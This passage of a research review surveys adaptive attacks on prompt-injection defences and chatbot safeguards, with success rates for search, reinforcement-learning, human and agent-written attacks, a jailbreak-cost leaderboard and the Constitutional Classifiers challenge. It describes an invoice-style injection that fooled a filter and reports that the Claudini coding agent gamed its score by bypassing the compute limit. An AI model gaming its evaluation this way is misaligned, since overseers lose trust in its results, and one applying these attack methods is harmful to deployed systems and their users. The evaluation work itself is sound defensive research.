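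Training defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt the internal signals that lead to harmful answers. StruQ and Meta SecAlign put trusted and untrusted text in separately labelled parts of the input. They train the model on examples with injected instructions so that it learns to follow only the trusted part.

Filters are separate classifiers that check text going into or out of the model and block whatever looks like an attack. The study tested four: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models of the same type as BERT, which the spam study used.

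The last group relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless one, such as a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text.

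### One attack loop with four kinds of search

All the attacks repeat four steps. They propose text, score how well it works on the defended system, select the best attempts and use them to improve the next proposals. They differ mainly in how they generate new text.

Gradient attacks use the model's derivatives to choose which words to replace. Nasr and colleagues used this method only against RPO.

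Reinforcement learning trains a second language model as the attacker. In each session, the attacker makes five attempts and receives the defended system's output and a score after each one. After 32 sessions on the same example, training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacker is also given the methods section of each defence's paper, which makes the attack fully adaptive.

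The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and asks a language model to write new versions of a few of them. To keep the pool varied, it stores the best attempt for each combination of length and diversity. A second language model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would give the search no sign of progress until it succeeded. ZOO had the same problem with decision trees, whose output stays the same under most small changes to the input. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per target.

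For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

### Static and adaptive results

Eight of the twelve defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work with simulated email, calendars and other tools. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. The search attack used 80 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The static attack is a standard message supplied with the benchmark. All figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the fourth column, which is for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini.

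| Defence | Static attack success | Search attack success | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
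| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting had looked much better in earlier static tests, where attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. In the re-test, it made almost no difference on Gemini under either kind of attack, though it helped on GPT-5 Mini.

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even without a defence, while the search attack succeeded on 75% of pairs. A developer who tested a new defence on this model with the static attack would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

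PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

Meta SecAlign is a specially trained version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, so it is not in the table. Its developers had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo. The search raised that to 96%, close to the 100% it reached against ordinary Llama. Combining Meta SecAlign with PIGuard was no better than using PIGuard alone. With PIGuard in front, the search succeeded on 64% of pairs against Meta SecAlign and 61% against ordinary Llama.

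The other training defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to image networks trained on weak or precomputed attacks, such as the FGSM-trained networks that PGD defeated.

Keeping part of a defence secret gave little protection. Against MELON with ordinary Llama, the search succeeded on 76% of pairs when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, by finding texts that triggered the harmful action only in the run with the user's real request. When the attacker knew the design, success rose to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack made the model perform a task other than the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

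Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

### Why gradient attacks are weak testers of text

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient gives, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no values in between. A gradient attack on text therefore works on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then converts the result to the nearest real tokens, often one position at a time. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the expected improvement may not appear. The attacker also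 cannot try every string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

A low score under a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform against other attacks. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that a standard gradient attack never succeeded against Meta SecAlign on a set of ordinary instructions, and that a version adapted to the defence succeeded 2.4% of the time. The tasks differ from those in AgentDojo, but a tester who saw only these results would hardly have expected 96% under search. Better gradient attacks may narrow the gap. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms written by AI agents reached 100% against the 70B version of Meta SecAlign.

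Nasr and colleagues regard search and reinforcement learning as more promising, but still less reliable than PGD is for images. Which of the two works better depends on the target and the particular method. *PISmith* (2026) tested a smaller, 8B version of Meta SecAlign and found that three search methods succeeded on 11% to 21% of examples when each had one final attempt. An earlier reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 48%, and the paper's own attack did better.

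### People against automated search

The search succeeded on 69% of the 29 AgentDojo scenarios that the competition also covered, using up to 800 queries per scenario. For each scenario, at least one competition participant succeeded.

This comparison favours the people in one respect, because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run with no restarts, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. The comparison is strong evidence that the search missed working attacks, but weaker evidence that a typical expert is better than the search.

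The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence in this kind of competition. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a defence and 23.8% worked with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but the share also depends on who took part and how often they resubmitted a text that had worked or failed. On another task, MELON cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, but an attacker needs only one success.

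### Objections to the tests

Real attackers may not have this much computing power or see this much of the system. For example, the search attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which few outsiders could obtain. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should try as hard as they can to break a defence, because a failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail. Their results also suggest that attacks often did not need much computing power. Depending on the model and defence, successful searches needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The human participants did not know which defences they faced, though they could watch the agent's reasoning.

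Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the attack's search with cheaper language models and estimated that testing all 80 pairs would cost under $200, even if every search used its full 800 queries.

Another objection is that the defences were tested on different benchmarks, eight on AgentDojo and the other four on three other collections. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% therefore do not show which defence is stronger. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Data Sentinel the way the original papers did, so those results are a fair check of the papers' claims. Even within AgentDojo, the gap between static and adaptive results partly reflects the number of attempts, since the static attack gets one and the adaptive search gets up to 800.

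Automatic graders can also be wrong, and an attack that optimises a grader's score may exploit the grader's mistakes. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend reading the attacks instead of relying on the score alone. This problem is more likely to affect the Circuit Breakers figure than the AgentDojo figures, because the attack's training reward included the score from HarmBench's own safety classifier. AgentDojo checks what the agent did, but its automatic check also failed at times, and human judges ruled on appeals from participants.

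Simple word matching makes attacks look more successful than they are. One benchmark, SEP, counts an injection as successful if a particular word appears in the model's answer, so "indicate" counts as a match for "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand and found 67 false successes. They replaced the rule with nine votes from three language models, all of which had to agree, and the new method made no errors on the same answers.

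A grader can also make a weak model look safe. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an undefended 8B Llama model had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks because it often failed to call its tools in the required format. An agent that can't use its tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions, so the attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks completed.

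### The response from Meta SecAlign's developers

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner helped develop Meta SecAlign and later worked on SecPO. They accept that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they attribute this to two faults in its training.

The first fault is that Meta SecAlign was trained on weak, fixed injections. The researchers instead trained SecPO adversarially. For each training example, a language model proposed 240 injections over 30 rounds, and the 8B Llama model trained on the one that came closest to working. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The researchers then reused those injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without generating new ones.

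The other fault lies in the training formula. Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection. Let y⁺ be an answer to the user's request and y⁻ an answer that obeys the attacker. If π is the model in training and π₀ the undefended model, Meta SecAlign's training raises:

m = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x′) ) − log( π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′) ) ]

β is a constant. The formula compares the new model with an undefended model that reads the injection and often obeys it. A modest improvement over such a poor standard already makes m large, and the pressure to improve further then fades. SecPO replaces x′ with x in both π₀ terms:

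m = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

The undefended model now receives the clean input, so it behaves as a perfectly defended model would. This change gives more weight to the examples where the injection misled the undefended model most.

Both changes lowered the attack's success rate. On SEP, a search attack against Qwen succeeded on 93.7% of examples when the model was trained with the Meta SecAlign method, 60.9% when it was trained on the stronger injections, and 13.3% when the new formula was used as well.

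On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues used the original, more resource-intensive version of the search, and one of its creators confirmed that they had reproduced it correctly. The search succeeded on 81.3% of pairs against Qwen with no defence, 78.8% with Meta SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The SecPO model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, against 89.7% for the undefended model, so an inability to use tools does not explain the lower attack success rate. The 8.8% represents seven successes in 80 pairs, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%.

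Training used a different search method from the ones in the tests, so the results are some evidence that the model resists unfamiliar attacks. But the tests relied on automated attacks, and people had found attacks that the automated search missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat the model. Many of the injections that still succeeded presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

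A related defence shows the risk of relying on one strong attack. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) scores each token of the model's answer during training instead of the answer as a whole. PISmith's trained attacker succeeded on 9.0% of SEP examples against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. Chen and colleagues then attacked the SecOPD model with their search attack, which succeeded on 86.7%. The search had 800 attempts per example and the trained attacker had 10, which may explain part of the difference. Retraining the model on SecPO's stronger injections lowered the search attack's success rate to 34.4%.

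*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a separate defence, which trains models on varied successful attacks, against six adaptive attacks. Search again worked best, and genetic search succeeded on 7.5% of AgentDojo cases for one small model and 5.0% for another.

Newer commercial models vary widely in how well they resist the same kind of search. Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 11.3% against GPT-5.5 and 90% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do not think prompt injection is solved.

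*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, found a similar gap between single and repeated attempts on recent models. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% when counting only the attacker's first message, but rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds in which the attacker could adapt. The combined results of three attacking models included up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Overall attack success rates were similar for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4.

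## Attack algorithms written by AI agents

The search attacks on language-model defences used one model to rewrite messages, but people had written the search procedure. In *Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and updated since, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) wrote the attack algorithms. The agents started from 33 published methods and produced algorithms that beat the earlier methods on two defended models.

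### A loop that improves algorithms

Each algorithm looks for a short string of tokens that, when added to a model's input, makes the model produce an output chosen by the attacker. The researchers scored each algorithm by the loss of the best string x it found:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | input with x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the chosen output, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the output.

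The main agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It repeated five steps:

1. Read the code and scores of all the methods tried so far.
2. Propose a new algorithm or a change to an old one.
3. Write it as a program.
4. Run it on a fixed set of targets.
5. Study the result and start again.

Every method got the same compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations, so an algorithm could not win by running longer. People could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

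### Results on two defended models

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a written safety policy. The attacker wants it to label a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 80% of these, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. With only 40 requests, each figure has a margin of error of 12 to 16 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

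The success rates also depend heavily on the test settings. The first version of the paper reported 40% for the best agent-written algorithm and at most 10% for earlier methods. That same algorithm scores 75% in the current version, so better algorithms do not explain the whole increase between versions.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The agent developed algorithms that made three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B) output random strings of tokens, and it never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B itself. Random strings have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so only a better search lowers the loss. The researchers then ran the best algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B on 50 ordinary instructions, counting a success when the model printed a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-written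 algorithm succeeded every time, while the best earlier method reached 82% after tuning.

This test differs from the one in which a search attack reached 96% against the same model, because there the agent had to carry out an attacker's action. A real attacker might also achieve less than 100%, because the algorithms inserted tokens directly and some of the resulting strings would turn into different tokens if typed as text.

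Unlike the search attack, the agent-written algorithms use the target's gradients. In LocalAlign's tests, a standard gradient attack had never succeeded against Meta SecAlign. A defence can therefore withstand the known gradient attacks and still fail against a better one, even if the attacker gains no new kind of access.

### Checks on the results

Testing on requests the agent had never seen was essential. After about 95 versions in the run against the safeguard, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game its score. It searched for lucky random starting points, then started each run from the best string of the previous one, which got around the compute limit. The loss on the training request fell from 1.188 to 0.028. On that score alone, these versions would have looked like the strongest attacks, but they did not work well on new requests.

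The researchers also tested whether the agent succeeded only because the earlier methods had poor settings. They used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to run 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a tenth of that method's loss. Many of the gains from tuning also disappeared on new targets.

The table shows the average loss on new random strings, where lower means a stronger attack. The first two columns of figures show results for the earlier method that did best on each model. The last column shows results for a single agent-written algorithm, one of the two with the lowest average loss.

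| Model | Role in the agent's work | Best earlier method | Best earlier method after tuning | Agent's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Development | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Development | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Development | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Test only | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | Test only | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agent's algorithm has an average loss of 1.85 across the five models, against 2.51 for the best single tuned method. But earlier methods did better on two of the models, including one that the agent had worked on. A tester should therefore use agent-written attacks as well as the older ones. The comparison also favours the agent somewhat, because the researchers tuned the earlier methods on Qwen alone, while the agent worked on three models.

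In separate runs, the researchers gave agents only GCG, the standard gradient attack on text, published in 2023. These agents did worse than those with the full library of earlier methods. With the full library, the agents mostly combined published methods and changed their settings. Claude and a second agent, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, independently combined the same two published methods, and their versions differed mainly in three numerical settings. The researchers saw no fundamentally new kind of attack, though they suggest that a setup with more room for small exploratory experiments might produce one.

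### Agents against published image defences

The agents in Claudini started with working attack code and a score that showed every small improvement. To break an unfamiliar defence, an agent must first get it to run and then work out how to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of image defences from 46 papers, and another 24 defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

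For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a standard L-infinity budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. In the conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Real research code | Course exercises |
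|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The gap between the columns shows how much of the difficulty lies in untidy code. The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. These scores predate Opus 4.6, the model behind the main agent in Claudini, so current agents can probably break more defences.

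The first version of the paper recorded where each attack stopped. The agent built the attack in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far with the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute usable gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Some failures came from gradient masking. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right remedy, although researchers had published several by 2018. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. Whichever model it ran on, the agent broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. A developer who treated the agent's failure as a passed test would have concluded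 that all 16 were robust.

Memorised attacks could have inflated the agent's scores, since other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences. Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the relevant attack paper, and its success rate barely improved. This suggests that memorisation did little to raise the early scores, though newer models may make better use of attacks in their training data.

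### AutoDojo and the defences that held

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive attacks on agents that use tools. Its attacker has much less information than the one in Claudini. It has no access to weights or gradients and doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask. Its only feedback is how many times each injected text succeeded over a set of user requests.

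A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is given the best attempts so far, ranked by that count. It proposes reasons why some worked and others failed, then writes one new injection, which the benchmark tries on the defended agent. After six rounds, the attacker keeps its best new injection. The same injection has to work for different user requests, because a real attacker who plants a message in a web page or a bill cannot rewrite it for each reader.

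Five defences had largely stopped AgentDojo's static attack when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack recovered success against four of them:

| Defence | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
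| Protect AI | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | A language model plans the agent's actions and checks each step | 2.6% | 6.4% |

One successful attack on PIGuard shows how the filters failed. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker controlled the text of the bill. The static attack was a direct instruction to the assistant to send money, so PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary invoice that named the attacker's account as the payee. It contained nothing that read as a command to an AI system, and the agent paid it.

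The fifth defence, Progent, restricts what the agent can do, whatever it reads. A language model turns the user's request into a policy on which tool calls are allowed, and a separate program blocks any call that breaks the policy. If the user asks for a summary of some messages, the policy may allow only tools that read data. A call that sends money then fails, however the attacker words the injection. AutoDojo's attacker adapts mainly by rewording the injection, so adapting helped it little.

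AutoDojo succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, slightly more than against DRIFT. Progent counts as the exception because the adaptive attack did little better against it than the static one, while the success rate against DRIFT more than doubled. Progent also relies on a language model to update its policy as the agent works. During development, the attack faced a version of Progent that used a different model for these updates than the version in the final test. An attacker who could practise against the real configuration might do better.

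Restricting actions can also prevent useful work. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points. Progent also resisted the adaptive attack on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, but it left two agents completing less than 7% of tasks there, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence.

Two other defences, CaMeL and ROPE, also resisted the attacks well. Both track where information came from and restrict how the agent can use anything from an untrusted source. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall on AgentDojo, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models tested.

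The figure of four out of five applies only to GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to only 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in just 0.3% of cases even without a defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective.

The wording of the user's request also matters. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 attacks on four user tasks. Static attacks on the same model without a defence also worked best on this second kind of task.

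### Agent-run attacks as a minimum standard

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand attacks developed by agents before anyone believes a claim that it is robust. It also proposes that anyone who introduces a new attack should compare it with older attacks that an agent has tuned.

Cost is a weak objection to using AI agents to write attacks, because it is small compared with the cost of developing most defences. Each run in Claudini used five A100 graphics processors and a coding subscription costing between $20 and $200. Attacking an image defence in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Testers who rent the models need no graphics processors of their own to run AutoDojo. Testing the 70B model, however, took larger processors.

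Results are harder to reproduce because two runs of an agent can produce different attacks and the models behind the agents keep changing. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard varied only from 24.9% to 28.0% across three models writing the injections, but no model was best on every group of tasks. One agent can also miss much of what another would find. *Adaptive Adversaries* showed this by pooling attacks from three models, which tripled the cost.

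An attack algorithm's effectiveness also depends on the target model. *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defence for agents, found that AutoDojo added little to AgentDojo's original attacks when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and left the AutoDojo results out of its main adaptive tests. It describes this finding as specific to that combination of attack and model. A standard that required only a run of AutoDojo would have been a weak test of this defence.

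Fixing the attacks in advance makes results easier to repeat, but it makes the test static. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a written procedure for auditing medical prediction models with four standard tests, including FGSM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, for $12 and $8 in total. GPT-4o completed 11 and cost $27. Such audits could help hospitals that now do no testing, but they do not look for weaknesses specific to each defence.

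Claudini partly solves this problem because each run of its agent produces an algorithm that other people can rerun exactly. Once published, these algorithms become known attacks that developers can train against. Testing later defences would therefore require a new run of the agent, not just the algorithms from the last one.

A minimum standard also encourages developers to do no more than it requires. AutoDojo's attacks against PIGuard succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a longer and better-informed search. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that six rounds with little information can miss many successful attacks. More rounds helped only slightly in AutoDojo's own tests on GPT-4o-mini, where doubling them to twelve raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0%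 to 30.8%. Telling the attacker why each attempt had failed lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent then ignored.

Publishing these tools creates a real risk of misuse. The Claudini researchers released all their algorithms, and Ma and colleagues released a library of ready-made injections. The Claudini algorithms need the target's weights, so they can be used directly only against open-weight models, including safeguards that companies may rely on. Keeping the algorithms secret would probably give only limited protection, since the agents built them mostly from published methods and anyone can buy access to a similar agent. Defenders gain more from open release when they can still change the model or add another layer of protection than when other people have already downloaded the weights, because nobody can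 recall those copies.

Because agents depend on known ideas, withstanding their attacks is limited evidence that a defence is secure. Agents did worse without the library of earlier attacks, and in AutoAdvExBench they got stuck on masked gradients even though the remedies were public. They are likely to be most useful against defences that resemble earlier ones, and least useful against new designs for which nobody has written an attack. The ring attack on KataGo came from training an opponent against the program, without earlier Go attacks to recombine. An agent that only recombined published methods could miss that kind of weakness.

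## Chatbot safeguards priced by the cost of breaking them

Attackers can break most defended models with enough effort, so a result of "broken" often doesn't show whether a defence is weak or strong. Testers can instead measure how much money or time, or how many attempts, an attacker needs to break a system reliably. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

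### What FAR.AI counted as a break

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched a leaderboard that estimates the dollar cost of breaking each model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covers five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area has 72 harmful requests, half of them technical and half plainly malicious.

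The researchers built attacks by combining 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it produced detailed, usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, they tried each combination on 8 requests per area, then on 24 others. They ran all 72 only if it succeeded on at least half at both stages.

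| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Skill made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones.

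The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An automated grader judged the answers, and people who checked 600 of them found that it had missed 24% of the real successes. If such misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because people found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models.

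### Two ways to compute the price

The costs in the table are the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten slight variations on a trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on 103:

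cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the share of combinations that pass the screen, V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number of those expected to pass both stages. R is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike. Suppose a request costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both stages, and R is 2. The cost is then 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $88.

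On this measure, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area, except in biology, where the estimate was above $14,200 for both models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as effective in every area tested. The technical report counts an attack that is universal in at least one area, and it reports finding none in biology for Grok 4.5.

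The two measures can also rank the areas in opposite orders. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest area to break on the first measure, at $24 in the announcement, but the most expensive of the four breakable areas on the second. The dollar figures also depend on the assumed attacker. Gemini's median cost ranged from $285 to $3,300 when the researchers changed only the number of requests used for screening. The order of the models stayed the same in all their checks.

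The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would include at least one that worked 95% of the time. When all the draws fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work. The researchers convert this limit into dollars. They report the same $14,200 wherever nothing worked, so the figure reflects the amount of testing and can't be used to rank Claude against GPT. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so a share just under 0.3% could still mean about 300,000 working attacks.

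### Why two models held

Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences. These can include filters on requests and answers, and monitors of a model's reasoning or internal signals. An attack that gets past one layer may still fail at the next. The researchers could not inspect the companies' systems, but one of their measurements partly supports this explanation. They sent the harmful requests without any attack and recorded how many the provider blocked before the model began to answer. Ranges cover the technical and plainly malicious requests.

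| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 0–3% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Biological | 81–83% | 97–100% | 100% | 81–100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | 0% | 100% | 3–20% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6–11% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81–94% |

Gemini and Grok blocked far more requests in biology than in other areas, and biology was also the area where random search failed against both. Early blocking can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few chemical or explosives requests at this stage and still withstood every attack. Its other layers must have stopped the attacks.

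A newer model is not necessarily harder to break. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other area Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first.

### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

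One of the layered defences that Timm and colleagues mention began as a prototype called Constitutional Classifiers. These filters learn from examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the prototype protected. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded.

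The software developer Simon Willison objected to this goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. The same objection applies to FAR.AI's count, which leaves out an attack that works on 70% of requests.

In automated tests, the classifiers lowered the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and raised computing needs by 23.7%, The Decoder reported.

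Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions of increasing difficulty. The safeguards held for five days. By the end, 339 people had sent more than 300,000 messages, four had passed all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak were good evidence that one was hard to find, but not that none existed.

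Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described a later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Timm and colleagues cite the later version when they recommend monitors that use a model's internal signals. They consider these monitors harder to bypass in many cases than filters that use only text.

### Open-weight models broken in minutes

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) measured attackers' effort in minutes. In May 2026 they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. Three attacks then succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of requests overall, and they took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes.

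The 15-minute attack was the most successful of the three. It was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. A tester who sent only direct requests would have given the model a perfect score.

FAR.AI found the same pattern in a newer Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% when attacked with the same short text every time. Davies estimates that open-weight models as a group are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

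### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A price can also be a number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

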